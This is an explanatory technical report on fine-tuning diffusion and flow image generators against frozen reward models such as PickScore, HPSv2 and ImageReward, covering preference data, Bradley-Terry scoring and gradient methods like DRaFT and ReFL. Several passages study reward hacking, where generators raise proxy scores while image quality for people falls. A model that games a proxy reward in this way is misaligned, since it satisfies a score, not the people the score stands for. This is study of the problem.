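# How frozen reward models guide diffusion model training, and how generators exploit them

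## Diffusion models, reward models and what freezing means

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes images or video by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Stable Diffusion and Imagen are well-known examples. Developers first train the model to imitate an enormous collection of captioned pictures, but imitation only partly teaches it to produce what users want. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual complaints: wrong numbers of objects, wrong colours, blur and artefacts, and unrequested explicit or violent content.

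Reward fine-tuning uses a separate network, the reward model, to give each generated image a score that should predict how much people would like it. Further training then adjusts the generator, the network that makes the images, so that its images score higher. In most of this work the reward model is frozen, which means it doesn't change while the generator trains.

### From noise to an image

Training a diffusion model starts by spoiling pictures. Take a clean image x₀ and some Gaussian noise ε of the same size, and mix them:

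xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

The step number t sets the proportions of picture and noise, from no noise at t = 0 to almost pure noise at t = T. The network receives the mixture, t and usually the picture's caption, and predicts the added noise. Its loss is the squared difference between that prediction and the true noise ε, so training doesn't require anyone to define what makes a picture good.

Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler starts with pure noise. At each step, the network estimates how much noise to remove, and the sampler moves to a slightly cleaner mixture. The original recipe takes about 1,000 steps (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025, *The Principles of Diffusion Models*), but faster samplers need far fewer. The early steps settle the overall layout, and the later ones add detail. Some samplers also add a little fresh noise at each step, while others are deterministic, so the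 same starting noise always produces the same picture.

The prompt is the text the user types. A text encoder turns it into numbers, which the network receives at every step. Stable Diffusion and many later systems work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end. Most reward models take pixels as input, so they need the decoded image.

### Guessing the finished image early

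At any point along the way, the network's noise estimate ε̂ also yields a guess at the finished picture. Rearranging the mixing formula gives it:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − σₜε̂) / αₜ

This takes one network call and skips all the remaining steps, but the guess is an average. Many clean images could have led to the same noisy xₜ, and a network trained on squared error minimizes that error by predicting their mean, as Lai and colleagues explain. If the noise hides whether a dog faces left or right, the guess blurs the two together. Near the end of sampling, few clean images are still plausible, so the guess is close to the final image.

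Reward fine-tuning methods often use the shortcut because it lets a reward model score an image long before the sampler has finished it. However, the reward model is then scoring a blurred average, and that score may not be very informative.

Large generators increasingly predict a velocity instead of the noise, according to *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates* (2026). In the most common version, called a flow model or rectified flow, t runs from 0 to 1, the mixture is xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and the network predicts v = ε − x₀, the direction of the straight line from image to noise. The sampler follows the predicted velocity in reverse, from noise to image. The one-step guess becomes x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v̂, which estimates the same average as before, as *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) notes.

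This report treats diffusion and flow models as one kind of model. *Less Noise, More Motion* (2026) describes them as a single family whose members differ mainly in the noise schedule and in how the loss weights the steps, and Lai and colleagues prove that any mixture of data and noise of this form can be turned into any other by rescaling it and changing its timing. One practical difference is that a flow model's usual sampler adds no randomness after the first draw of noise, which complicates training methods that need to know how probable each step was.

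### What the training maximises

A reward model takes an image x₀ and usually its prompt c, and returns a single number, r(x₀, c). An early and very simple example is the LAION aesthetics predictor, a linear model fitted to 176,000 human ratings. It sits on top of CLIP, a network that turns images into vectors. Later reward models mostly learned from people's choices between two images for the same prompt.

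Reward fine-tuning then looks for generator weights θ that maximise

J(θ) = E[ r(x₀, c) ]

The E is an average over prompts from a training list and over the images that the generator makes for them. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) states the objective in this form, and most later work starts from it or from something close. The objective evaluates only the generator's own images, whereas the original training compared the network's output with real data at every update.

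J also contains nothing to keep the generator near its starting point. If one image scored higher than every other for some prompt, a generator that maximised J perfectly would return that image for that prompt whatever the noise. Many methods therefore subtract a penalty and maximise E[ r(x₀, c) ] − β·KL, where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the generator and a reference model, normally a copy of the generator from before fine-tuning.

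The divergence measures how much more probable an image is under the trained generator than under the reference model, on a logarithmic scale, averaged over the images that the trained generator makes. Suppose that the reference model, given "a beach", makes sunny pictures half the time and grey ones the other half, and that the trained generator makes only the sunny ones, in the same proportions relative to each other. Each picture it makes is now twice as probable as before, so the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. Identical generators have a divergence of zero. The divergence is not symmetric. Swapping the two models in the beach example makes it infinite, because the reference model makes grey pictures that the trained generator never would.

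Training usually updates the model through LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A layer that used to compute W₀x now computes W₀x + BAx. The original weights W₀ stay fixed, and training changes only B and A, two thin matrices. For a layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights and a rank of 8, there are 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. LoRA is used mainly because it saves memory, but it also keeps the whole change separate from the original weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, multiplied this change by a factor to get models part-way between the original and the fine-tuned one, and added together changes trained on different rewards.

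### What is frozen, and why

"Frozen" describes the reward model's weights. From the first update to the last, the same image with the same prompt gets the same score. A frozen network can still take an active part in the computation. Some methods send the gradient of the score back through the reward model to the image, and from there into the generator; the reward model's weights shape that gradient and do not move. (LoRA papers also call the generator's original weights frozen. The added matrices move, so the generator as a whole does change.)

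The images that a frozen reward model scores change as the generator trains. The reward model learned from images made by particular generators at a particular time. Each update moves the new generator's images a little further from those, and the frozen reward model cannot adjust. Reward hacking, in which the score rises while people like the images less, starts from this mismatch.

Occasionally, a reward model is only partly frozen. *CoRe* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) builds a reward model for video that takes its features from the generator's own layers and adds only a small scoring head. In such a design, training the generator changes the features the head receives, even if the head's own weights stay fixed.

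One reason to freeze a reward model is to save money on human feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that using human feedback directly as the reward would be "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A learned reward model removes most of that cost, and freezing it removes the rest, because nobody labels anything once the generator's training has begun. For images, Clark and colleagues report that the method of Black and colleagues used 50,000 scores to reach 7.4 on the LAION predictor, with 45 animal names as prompts. Christiano's contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At that pace, a person scoring the images instead of the reward model would need roughly 40 to 70 hours for this one small run.

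Keeping a reward model up to date costs less than that, but it complicates training. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried both updating and freezing the reward model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In their "online" runs, they retrained it 19 times after the first fit, using fresh samples from the language model being trained, and paused the run whenever the labellers fell behind. In the "offline" runs, they trained it once on samples from the original language model and then froze it.

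A frozen reward model is also easier to optimise against, because its scores don't shift during training. Christiano and colleagues, whose reward model kept changing, used only policy gradient methods because those cope better with a shifting reward, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, warns of the same problem. Freezing also makes scores comparable. A score of 7.4 means the same thing at update 100, at update 10,000 and in another group's experiment, so researchers can plot two methods' curves on one chart, though this compares the methods only on the proxy reward.

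Freezing is also convenient because a laboratory with no budget for labelling can use a reward model that another group has already built. Clark and colleagues did this with PickScore and Human Preference Score v2, which were both built from human judgements of generated images. A laboratory that reuses a reward model also inherits any errors in the annotators' judgements or instructions.

In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, freezing the reward model led to worse summaries of Reddit posts. Labellers preferred the model trained online, with a reward model updated during training, to the offline version with a frozen one 71% of the time. On two tasks that asked only for a change of style, the two versions came out about even. These were text models from 2019, so the numbers do not carry over to images, but it is plausible that elsewhere, too, an outdated reward model does more harm on harder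 tasks that need more human data.

### Steering the sampling instead

A frozen network can also influence images through guidance. In classifier guidance, a classifier estimates whether the half-finished image has some property, and at each step the sampler adds the classifier's gradient, times a chosen weight, to the generator's direction. A reward model can replace the classifier. The sampler computes the one-step guess x̂₀, the reward model scores it, and the sampler shifts xₜ slightly in the direction that raises the score. Guidance uses the gradient to change the image, whereas fine-tuning uses it to change the generator's weights.

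Fine-tuning changes the generator's weights and guidance does not, so a fine-tuned generator keeps what it learned when the reward model is removed, while a guided one goes back to producing its old pictures. Guidance also adds computation to every image, whereas fine-tuning does its extra computation once, in advance.

The goal can still be the same. In *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) start from the distribution that maximises the penalised objective above, in which each image's probability under the reference model is multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled. They show how to sample from it by adding a correction to an unchanged generator. They also show that guidance is still vulnerable to the reward model's faults. When they used PickScore to guide generation for a prompt describing a cockatoo in sunglasses, weak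 guidance made hardly any difference and strong guidance filled the picture with artefacts. They attribute this to the gradient, which can act like an adversarial attack on the image when the reward changes unevenly from one image to the next.

In classifier-free guidance, the sampler runs the generator with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference between the two outputs. It uses no second network. The setting is routine, including with fine-tuned generators, and Clark and colleagues kept it on throughout their experiments.

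### From Atari games to flow models

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared clips one or two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices, and an agent trained on the model's scores. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. These steps all ran at the same time, so the reward model was not frozen. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and added the KL penalty. Their offline variant is the closest forerunner of what image researchers do now. Chatbot developers later made the method famous as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

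The image reward models ImageReward, PickScore and Human Preference Score v2 followed in 2023, as did most of the basic ways of training against them. Some of these methods, including DDPO by Black and colleagues, use policy gradients. Others, including DRaFT by Clark and colleagues, send the reward model's gradient back through the sampling steps.

Flow-GRPO, a policy gradient method, brought reinforcement learning to flow models in 2025. Successors soon followed, such as *DenseGRPO* (2026), which replaces the single reward at the end of sampling with denser feedback. Flow-GRPO was still a baseline in October 2026, when *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) reported training 36 to 41 times faster than it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Video generators are now fine-tuned with rewards too, and some of their reward models score the noisy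 latents directly because decoding every clip into pixels is slow. In September 2026, Su and colleagues still described the common method as training a reward model on human preferences, then optimising the generator against it.

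## How a reward model is trained on human preferences, and what it misses

The LAION aesthetics predictor was trained on people's ratings of how much they liked an image, on a scale from 1 to 10. Later reward models mostly learn from people's choices between images, which avoids the problem that two people who like an image equally may give it different scores.

### Collecting the comparisons

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited annotators through a data company. Each prompt came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and images from Stable Diffusion users, and had four to nine images. Annotators rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked all the images for that prompt. A ranking of k images contains k(k − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so nine images can yield 36. Two months of annotation produced 136,892 comparisons for 8,878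 prompts.

Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application instead. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and chose one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user chose again. Their training set has 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 users. These users knew what they wanted from their prompts, whereas a paid annotator has to guess. But volunteers also reuse prompts. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, found that prompts appearing more than 50 times account for 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's comparisons. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequently repeated prompts less weight in training.

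Wu and colleagues went back to paid workers, hiring 57 people who made 798,090 choices. In the training set, one person ranked four images for each prompt, which gives six pairs. They also had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts, because users had filled them with style words that sometimes contradicted each other. The word "artstation", the name of an art website, appeared in 28.5% of the original prompts.

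### From comparisons to a score

A reward model has to return one number per image, but the data contain only wins and losses. The usual bridge, according to *MJ-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the chance of people preferring image A to image B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

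Suppose A scores 2.5 and B scores 1.5. The gap is 1, and 1 / (1 + 0.37) is 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. A gap of 2 implies 88%, a gap of 3 implies 95%, and equal scores imply 50%.

Training adjusts the network to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible. For a pair in which people preferred image w to image l, the loss is

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

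In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B. The size of the gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the option the annotator did not choose, which is 0.27 if the annotator chose A and 0.73 if the annotator chose B. Pairs that the model already orders correctly and confidently therefore hardly change the model.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt changes no prediction, and since annotators compare images within a prompt, the data don't show whether a 5 for "a beach" is as good as a 5 for "a cat". The difference also reflects how consistently annotators prefer one image, rather than how strongly they prefer it. If they all choose an image because of a trivial improvement, training keeps widening the gap between the two scores. An image that half the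 annotators love and half hate ends up with the same score as a dull alternative.

The reward models PickScore (Kirstain et al.) and HPSv2 (Wu et al.) use a softmax over the two scores, which is the same formula written differently. PickScore's training counts a tie as half a win for each image. The 73% rule holds only in the units the loss uses. Papers often report HPSv2 as a raw similarity of around 0.28, but training multiplies that similarity by a large learned factor before comparing two images.

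### The reward models in common use

All of these models start from a backbone, a network already trained on other data to relate images and text. The early ones use CLIP or BLIP. CLIP turns the image and the prompt into separate vectors, and PickScore and HPSv2 score an image by how closely the two vectors align. ImageReward uses BLIP, which lets the text and image features interact before a small network produces the score. Xu and colleagues got 65.1% accuracy with BLIP and 63.0% with CLIP, and had to keep 70% of BLIP's layers fixed to limit overfitting.

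The LAION predictor never receives the prompt. In *LAION-AESTHETICS*, Schuhmann (2022) fit the second version to the 176,000 ratings of generated images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 rated photographs. Larger networks had lower prediction error, but he kept the linear one because he thought its rankings looked best.

In 2025 reward models moved to vision-language models, which are chatbots that accept images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 1.17 million comparisons among real photographs and images from 16 generators. The model predicts a mean and a spread for each image's score, then averages the Bradley-Terry probability over the two images' score distributions to reduce the effect of unreliable labels. Most of the improvement came from the vision-language model itself. On HPSv3's own test set, accuracy was 63.5% with CLIP, 76.3% with the vision-language model and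 an ordinary loss, and 76.9% with the spread added.

*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2025) introduced UnifiedReward, a single model for judging images and video. It takes about one second to answer directly and three to answer with a short explanation. At one second each, the 50,000 scores in the small DDPO run described earlier would take 14 hours in sequence. A later version, from *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025), reasons step by step before judging.

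Several more arrived in 2026. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends HPSv3 with 212,000 comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a recent generator, and labels text fidelity separately from beauty. It also takes the number of reinforcement learning updates so far as an input, so the same picture can get a different score later in training even though the weights are fixed. *DiT-Reward* (2026) builds the reward model from an image generator's internal features. The largest human data set belongs to Arena, a website where users vote blind between the outputs of two models. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained on about 5 million of its votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026. (RewardDance and other very large or pairwise reward models come up later, among the remedies.)

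| Reward model | Backbone and approximate size | Human data | Source of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION predictor | CLIP ViT-L/14, under 0.5 billion parameters | Ratings from 1 to 10 | Early generators, logos, photographs |
| ImageReward | BLIP, under 0.5 billion | 137,000 pairs | Stable Diffusion |
| PickScore | CLIP ViT-H/14, 1 billion | 584,000 pairs | Stable Diffusion 2.1 and XL, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 |
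| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14, 1 billion | 645,000 pairs for training | Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2, CogView2, photographs |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 1.17 million pairs | 16 generators, photographs |
| HPSv3++ | Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | HPSv3's data and 212,000 new pairs | Qwen-Image for the new pairs |
| Arena model | Qwen3.6, 27 billion | About 5 million votes | Over 100 generators |

HPSv2.1 is a later version of HPSv2. *MJ-Bench* groups it with PickScore as a scorer of general preference. HPSv2.1 and HPSv2 have different weights, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

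### How well they agree with people

The standard test is to show a reward model pairs that it hasn't trained on and count how often it gives the higher score to the image that people chose. Ma and colleagues list these percentages on four test sets:

| Reward model | HPSv3 test | HPSv2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 72.8 | 66.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
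| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| LAION predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| CLIP, no preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |

The columns aren't comparable with each other. Kirstain and colleagues gave half credit when either the prediction or the label was a tie. Random guessing scored 56.8% under their rules, the same as the LAION predictor on Pick-a-Pic.

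A score of 65% is close to the rate at which ImageReward's annotators agreed, since two of them chose the same image in 65.3% of pairs. On HPSv2's test set, Wu and colleagues found that two people agreed 78.1% of the time, and that one person matched the averaged ranking 85.0% of the time. HPSv2 reached 83.3% because it had learned an average from many people. PickScore's 70.5% beat the 68.0% of human "experts", but these experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they had to guess what a stranger had wanted.

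These averages probably overstate how well reward models can guide training. In HPSv2's data, annotators agreed on 93.1% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65.2% of pairs comparing it with its predecessor, version 1.4. A reward model can score well overall by getting the pairs with a clear winner right. Fine-tuning, however, compares images from the same generator, which are usually close in quality.

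*HPSv3++* addresses this by collecting only pairs of images from the same generator, and its reward model agrees with people on 79.1% of pairs for beauty and 88.1% for text fidelity. These figures are somewhat inflated because, before the pairs were split into training and test sets, an automatic filter removed the roughly 30% where both HPSv3 and a Qwen chatbot disagreed with the human label.

### Shared parents

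Researchers often check a generator trained on one reward model by scoring its images with another, known as a held-out reward model. The check is less informative if the two reward models are likely to make the same mistakes.

PickScore and HPSv2, which are often used together, are both fine-tuned from the same CLIP ViT-H/14. Fine-tuning took only 4,000 steps for each, and less than an hour on eight GPUs for PickScore. Both may well miss whatever CLIP misses in an image. The LAION predictor uses a smaller CLIP model. ImageReward has a different backbone, but its prompts come from DiffusionDB, as do most of HPSv2's.

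HPSv3 has a new backbone, but Ma and colleagues built its dataset by extending HPSv2's and selected the photographs with the LAION predictor. HPSv3++ starts from an HPSv3 variant. Stable Diffusion 1 was also trained on images selected with the LAION predictor, so its outputs had already shifted towards images the predictor scores highly before any reward fine-tuning began.

Among recent models, HPSv3, HPSv3++, the Arena model and one version of UnifiedReward all use backbones from Alibaba's Qwen family. A held-out score can still be useful. PickScore and HPSv2 learned from different people looking at different images, and their accuracies differ by several points on most test sets. But a rise in both scores is weaker evidence than a rise in two fully independent scores would be. Human votes avoid the shared backbone, but the same pool of voters can still supply both the training data and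 the evaluation. Ban and colleagues, for example, trained their reward model on votes from Arena and then measured success by the votes on Arena's leaderboard.

### What the training data leave out

**Newer generators.** HPSv2 was trained on photographs and on images from four 2022 generators. Its accuracy falls from 83.3% on its own test set to 65.3% on HPSv3's, and PickScore's falls from 79.8% to 65.6% on the same two sets. The sets also differ in their annotators and prompts, so newer generators may not explain the whole drop. HPSv3 is becoming outdated too, and *HPSv3++* shows it scoring some off-topic or low-quality pictures above good ones from recent generators.

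A reward model learns the tastes of the people who labelled its training data. Of HPSv2's 57 workers, 50 were under about 35, and none had special training in art. Their written guidelines told them to favour a clearly better-looking image even if the other matched the prompt more closely, and a generator trained on HPSv2 inherits that trade-off. Wu and colleagues add that HPSv2's prompts neglect whole subjects, such as logos and graphic design. A single score also averages out differences between users. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used these records to fit separate rewards for the 631 most active users.

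Reward models can miss fine detail because they work from shrunken images. HPSv3 shrinks its training images to about 448 pixels a side, and the CLIP models behind PickScore and HPSv2 take images of 224 pixels a side. Shrinking a 1,024 by 1,024 image to these sizes removes about 80% of its pixels for HPSv3 and 95% for the other two. Flaws that disappear when the image is shrunk cannot lower its score. Wu and colleagues say they did not study resolution.

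Preference data sets compare different images for the same prompt. Annotators can often choose on looks, so a reward model can often predict their choices without counting objects carefully. According to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), preference training weakens a vision-language model's ability to count and to match colours to objects. The paper proposes adding pairs that share an image but differ in the prompt. Reinforcement learning with the resulting reward model raised scores by an average of 5.5% on GenEval, which tests whether the requested objects, counts, colours and positions appear. The reward model also beat HPSv3, which was trained on six times as many preference pairs.

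**The strange images that optimisation produces.** As a generator trains, its images become less like the ones annotators compared, so the reward model has to extrapolate when it scores them. *HPSv3++* reports that the spread of HPSv3's scores shrank from 1.07 to 0.82 during reinforcement learning as the images grew more alike, so the scores separated the images less. The spread of HPSv3++'s scores grew from 1.23 to 2.67, but its training explicitly rewarded a wide spread, so this alone doesn't show better judgement. The discussion of how to measure reward hacking covers a more direct test, on images with and without artifacts.

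### When a richer picture scores lower

One fault may come from the backbone itself. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a detailed picture contains a great deal that its caption doesn't mention. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, a paper at the computer vision conference ICCV, argue that CLIP-style scorers therefore penalise detail. They split the information in an image v into the part it shares with the text t and the part it adds:

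I(v) = I(v; t) + I(v | t)

They then approximate the CLIP score as

CLIP(v, t) ≈ I(v; t) / √( I(t) · I(v) )

If a prompt has 4 units of information, a plain image that covers all 4 and adds 5 more scores 4 / √(4 × 9), or 0.67. A richer image that covers the same 4 and adds 12 scores 4 / √(4 × 16), or 0.50. The richer image scores lower even though both do everything the prompt asked. The formula is more an analogy than a derivation, since CLIP computes the angle between two vectors, but its prediction can be tested.

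To test this, Ba and colleagues had language models add fitting detail and style to 800 short prompts. Six generators made images from both the original and expanded prompts. The table gives average scores, first for images from the original prompts and then for those from the expanded ones.

| Generator | CLIP | ImageReward | HPSv2 | PickScore | LAION predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336, 0.309 | 0.188, −0.078 | 0.267, 0.264 | 20.69, 20.40 | 5.88, 6.17 |
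| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.367, 0.338 | 0.719, 0.687 | 0.272, 0.271 | 21.85, 21.79 | 6.45, 6.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 0.340, 0.326 | 0.955, 0.914 | 0.277, 0.276 | 22.03, 22.01 | 6.56, 6.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.356, 0.334 | 1.038, 0.955 | 0.277, 0.276 | 21.95, 21.85 | 6.40, 6.70 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.349, 0.335 | 0.974, 0.893 | 0.277, 0.276 | 21.74, 21.66 | 6.44, 6.69 |
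| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333, 0.326 | 0.982, 0.967 | 0.279, 0.278 | 22.02, 21.90 | 6.64, 6.85 |

For all six generators, every scorer that takes the prompt as input gave the richer images a lower average score than the plain ones. The LAION predictor, which does not use the prompt, always gave the richer images a higher average. The differences were small for the preference-trained models. By the Bradley-Terry formula, PickScore's gaps correspond to people choosing the plain image only about 51% to 57% of the time. An optimiser can still follow such small differences in score for thousands of steps.

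The weak point is that Ba and colleagues assumed the richer image was better instead of asking people which they preferred. They filtered out prompts that had changed the subject, and experts who checked 1,000 items from the larger data set described below found 95% of the images acceptable. However, an image can match its prompt and still be cluttered.

Their remedy starts from 360,000 Pick-a-Pic prompts. For each prompt, they kept the rejected and preferred images and added a third, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated from an enriched version of the prompt. They then trained two models from CLIP ViT-H/14. The first, ICT, learns to score how fully an image shows what the text describes. The score has a maximum, and once the image shows everything in the text, extra detail doesn't lower it. The second, HP, takes only the image as input and learns to rank the enriched-prompt image above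 the preferred one, and the preferred one above the rejected one. They multiply the two scores to get a combined reward, ICT-HP.

On held-out triplets, ICT-HP averaged 88.8% accuracy against PickScore's 79.0%. ICT-HP ranked the new image above the old preferred one 100% of the time, but the new image always came from a much stronger generator, so the model may simply have learned to recognise that generator's output. Even PickScore ranked the new image higher 75.4% of the time. On the pairs that people had actually judged, ICT-HP's accuracy was 66.4%, below PickScore's 74.8% and only slightly above the 64.3% of CLIP without fine-tuning. PickScore was trained on this kind of data, but ICT-HP was too, in part.

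The fine-tuning experiment is more convincing. Ba and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo against each reward in turn, using a version of DRaFT that sends gradients through the last three of eight sampling steps. The original generator scored 0.69 on GenEval. Training on plain CLIP reduced this to 0.13. PickScore reduced it to 0.66, lowered the colour component from 0.80 to 0.74, and distorted styles. HPSv2 left the overall score at 0.69, ImageReward and ICT-HP raised it to 0.70, and ICT alone raised it to 0.71.

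Ten annotators then compared images for 300 prompts. They preferred the ICT-HP generator to the original 67.3% of the time and to the PickScore generator 71.4% of the time. They preferred the generator trained with HP alone 70.9% and 61.7% of the time, respectively. No one compared the PickScore, HPSv2 or ImageReward generators directly with the original, so the claim that existing reward models degrade strong generators rests mostly on automatic scores and example pictures. The claim looks right for raw CLIP and plausible for PickScore. For HPSv2 and ImageReward, the GenEval results are better evidence that the reward models failed to help than that they did harm.

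Whether extra detail is welcome also depends on the prompt. It may suit an Impressionist country road but not a minimalist icon. Ban and colleagues therefore have a language model label each prompt as strict, neutral or open, and their training penalises unrequested additions only for strict prompts. On 400 prompts, two of the researchers agreed with the model 89.5% of the time about which were strict.

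## Training the generator with gradients from the reward model

Because a reward model is a neural network, it can be differentiated to find how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the score. This gradient shows what to change in an image, which the score alone does not. Reward backpropagation passes the gradient back through the generator to update its weights.

### One update, step by step

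DRaFT, the method of Clark and colleagues, is a plain example. With Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the generator and HPSv2 as the reward model, one update goes like this:

1. Draw a prompt and some starting noise, run the 50 sampling steps, and decode the final latent into an image.
2. Score the image with HPSv2.
3. Compute the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, so this gradient is a list of 786,432 numbers.
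4. Carry the gradient back through the decoder, which gives a gradient with respect to the latent.
5. Carry it back through one or more denoising steps, which gives a gradient with respect to the LoRA weights.
6. Move the LoRA weights a small distance in the direction that raises the score.

Steps 3 to 5 apply the chain rule. If z₀ is the final latent, x the decoded image and θ the LoRA weights, then

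∂r/∂θ = ∂r/∂x · ∂x/∂z₀ · ∂z₀/∂θ

The reward model and the decoder are both frozen, but gradients still pass through them. In a toy reward model with one pixel, x, and one weight, 3, the reward is r = 3x. The gradient of the reward with respect to the pixel is 3, the value of the weight, and using this gradient doesn't require changing the weight.

The difficulty is memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results from inside the network for every step it passes through. Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, put the memory needed to differentiate through all 50 steps of Stable Diffusion at about 1 terabyte for a single image. Training LoRA weights instead of the full network halves that. Gradient checkpointing, which stores a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass,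 brings it down to 15 gigabytes, but each update then takes about twice as much processing.

### One algorithm, with the gradient cut in different places

A stop-gradient leaves a value unchanged but makes the chain rule treat it as a constant. Clark and colleagues use it to write several methods as one algorithm, and the methods differ mainly in the step at which they apply it. The sampler counts down from step T to step 1, and the algorithm applies a stop-gradient to the latent at a chosen step. Earlier sampling steps still affect the image, but no gradient reaches them.

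| Method | Steps that receive a gradient | What the reward model scores |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | One, picked at random near the end | The one-step guess x̂₀ from that step |
| DRaFT | All | The finished image |
| DRaFT-K | The last K | The finished image |
| DRaFT-LV | The last, repeated with fresh noise | The finished image and its re-noised copies, denoised again |

Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL, the first of these methods, together with ImageReward. To find out how early in a 40-step run the reward model could tell good images from bad, they scored the one-step guess at the final image at every step. Up to step 15 every guess scored badly, between 15 and 30 the better images began to stand out, and after 30 the scores separated them fairly well. ReFL therefore picks a random step among the last ten, predicts the final image directly from there, scores it, and updates the generator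 using the gradient through that step only. It also mixes in the ordinary denoising loss on real pictures to slow overfitting. In a human comparison on 466 real user prompts, the tuned generator won 58.8% of the time against Stable Diffusion 1.4.

DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") computes several gradients from each finished image. It adds a little fresh noise to the image, runs the last denoising step again, and scores the result. It repeats this n times and sums the gradients. Generating a new image takes 50 network calls, while each extra noised copy takes only one more forward and backward pass.

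The two groups got different results from training on only the last denoising step. Xu and colleagues reported that it was very unstable and gave bad results, so they trained on a randomly chosen late step instead. Clark and colleagues trained on only the last step and did slightly better than ReFL. Their set-ups differed in several ways. For example, Clark's group trained LoRA weights in full precision, while Xu's fine-tuned in half precision. Neither group isolated the cause of the different results. Later groups have used last-step training without trouble.

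### Why backpropagating through every step did worse

DRaFT with all 50 steps computes the exact gradient of the score, and one might expect it to win. Clark and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPSv2 for 10,000 updates with each variant and got these HPSv2 scores on test prompts:

| Training | HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-30 | 0.312 |
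| DRaFT-10 | 0.343 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |
| DRaFT-1 | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-5 | 0.350 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

These runs had equal numbers of updates, so the long chains lost even before counting their extra computation.

A flow model with two sampling steps shows what goes wrong. Let h₂ and h₁ be the step sizes and v the predicted velocity. The sampler computes x₁ = x₂ − h₂v(x₂) and then x₀ = x₁ − h₁v(x₁). Differentiating with respect to the weights gives

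∂x₀/∂θ = −h₁ ∂v(x₁)/∂θ − h₂ ∂v(x₂)/∂θ + h₁h₂ · ∂v(x₁)/∂x₁ · ∂v(x₂)/∂θ

Two of these terms are the direct effects of the two steps. The product at the end, often called the nested gradient, appears because changing the earlier step also changes the input to the later one. With 50 steps, the nested terms contain products of up to 49 such factors. If every step increased the gradient by 20%, ten steps would multiply it by about 6 and 50 steps by about 9,000.

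Clark and colleagues found that gradients explode as K grows. Clipping, which caps the gradient's length, helped the 50-step version a lot but did not close the gap. For DRaFT-1, any cap from 0.001 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

Clipping can't correct the gradient's direction, which also changes with K. For K above 30, the gradient is nearly orthogonal to the K = 1 gradient. The exact gradient is the worse guide, probably because a derivative only describes a vanishingly small step. If the score swings wildly as the weights change, the slope at one point doesn't reliably predict the effect of a realistic step.

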